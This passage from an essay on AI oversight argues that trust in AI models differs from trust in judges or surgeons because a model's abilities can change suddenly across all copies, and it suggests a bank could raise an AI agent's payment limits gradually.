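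A company can also delay a model's release without delaying its development. METR points out that the dangers it studies can arise before a model is public, because developers use their strongest models internally. A company that kept a finished model for its own researchers would protect customers from its unexpected abilities, but its staff would still be exposed to them, and outsiders would have less chance to discover them.

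### The case for trusting without predicting

The opposite view is that people often trust each other without being able to predict each other. Someone who takes a dispute to court doesn't know what the judge will decide, and would have little need for a judge if they did. Patients rely on surgeons to deal with complications the patients couldn't have imagined. The argument from Vingean uncertainty supports this view, since expertise is often most useful when the expert does something we would not have thought of.

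However, we know a good deal about judges and surgeons besides their past decisions. They trained for years under supervision, they can lose their jobs or be sued, and their abilities change slowly. A surgeon who was competent last month will almost certainly be competent today. An AI model can change overnight, and every copy of it changes at once. A hospital group's 1,000 doctors are very unlikely to all start making the same new mistake on the same day, but 1,000 copies of a model could do so after one update.

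The comparison works better for the companies that make AI systems and the organisations that check them. They have reputations, legal duties and staff who can be held to a promise, so Baier's idea of trust applies to them. But even if we trust a developer to test honestly, we still have to decide how much freedom to give its latest model, because the model's abilities can surprise an honest developer too.

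A bank that can't yet predict how well a new employee will work might let them approve payments of up to £500, then raise the limit as they build up a record. It could do the same with an AI agent. But each time the developer replaced the model, the bank would have to decide how much of the old record still counted, and it should usually lower the limit until it had tested the new version on its own payments.
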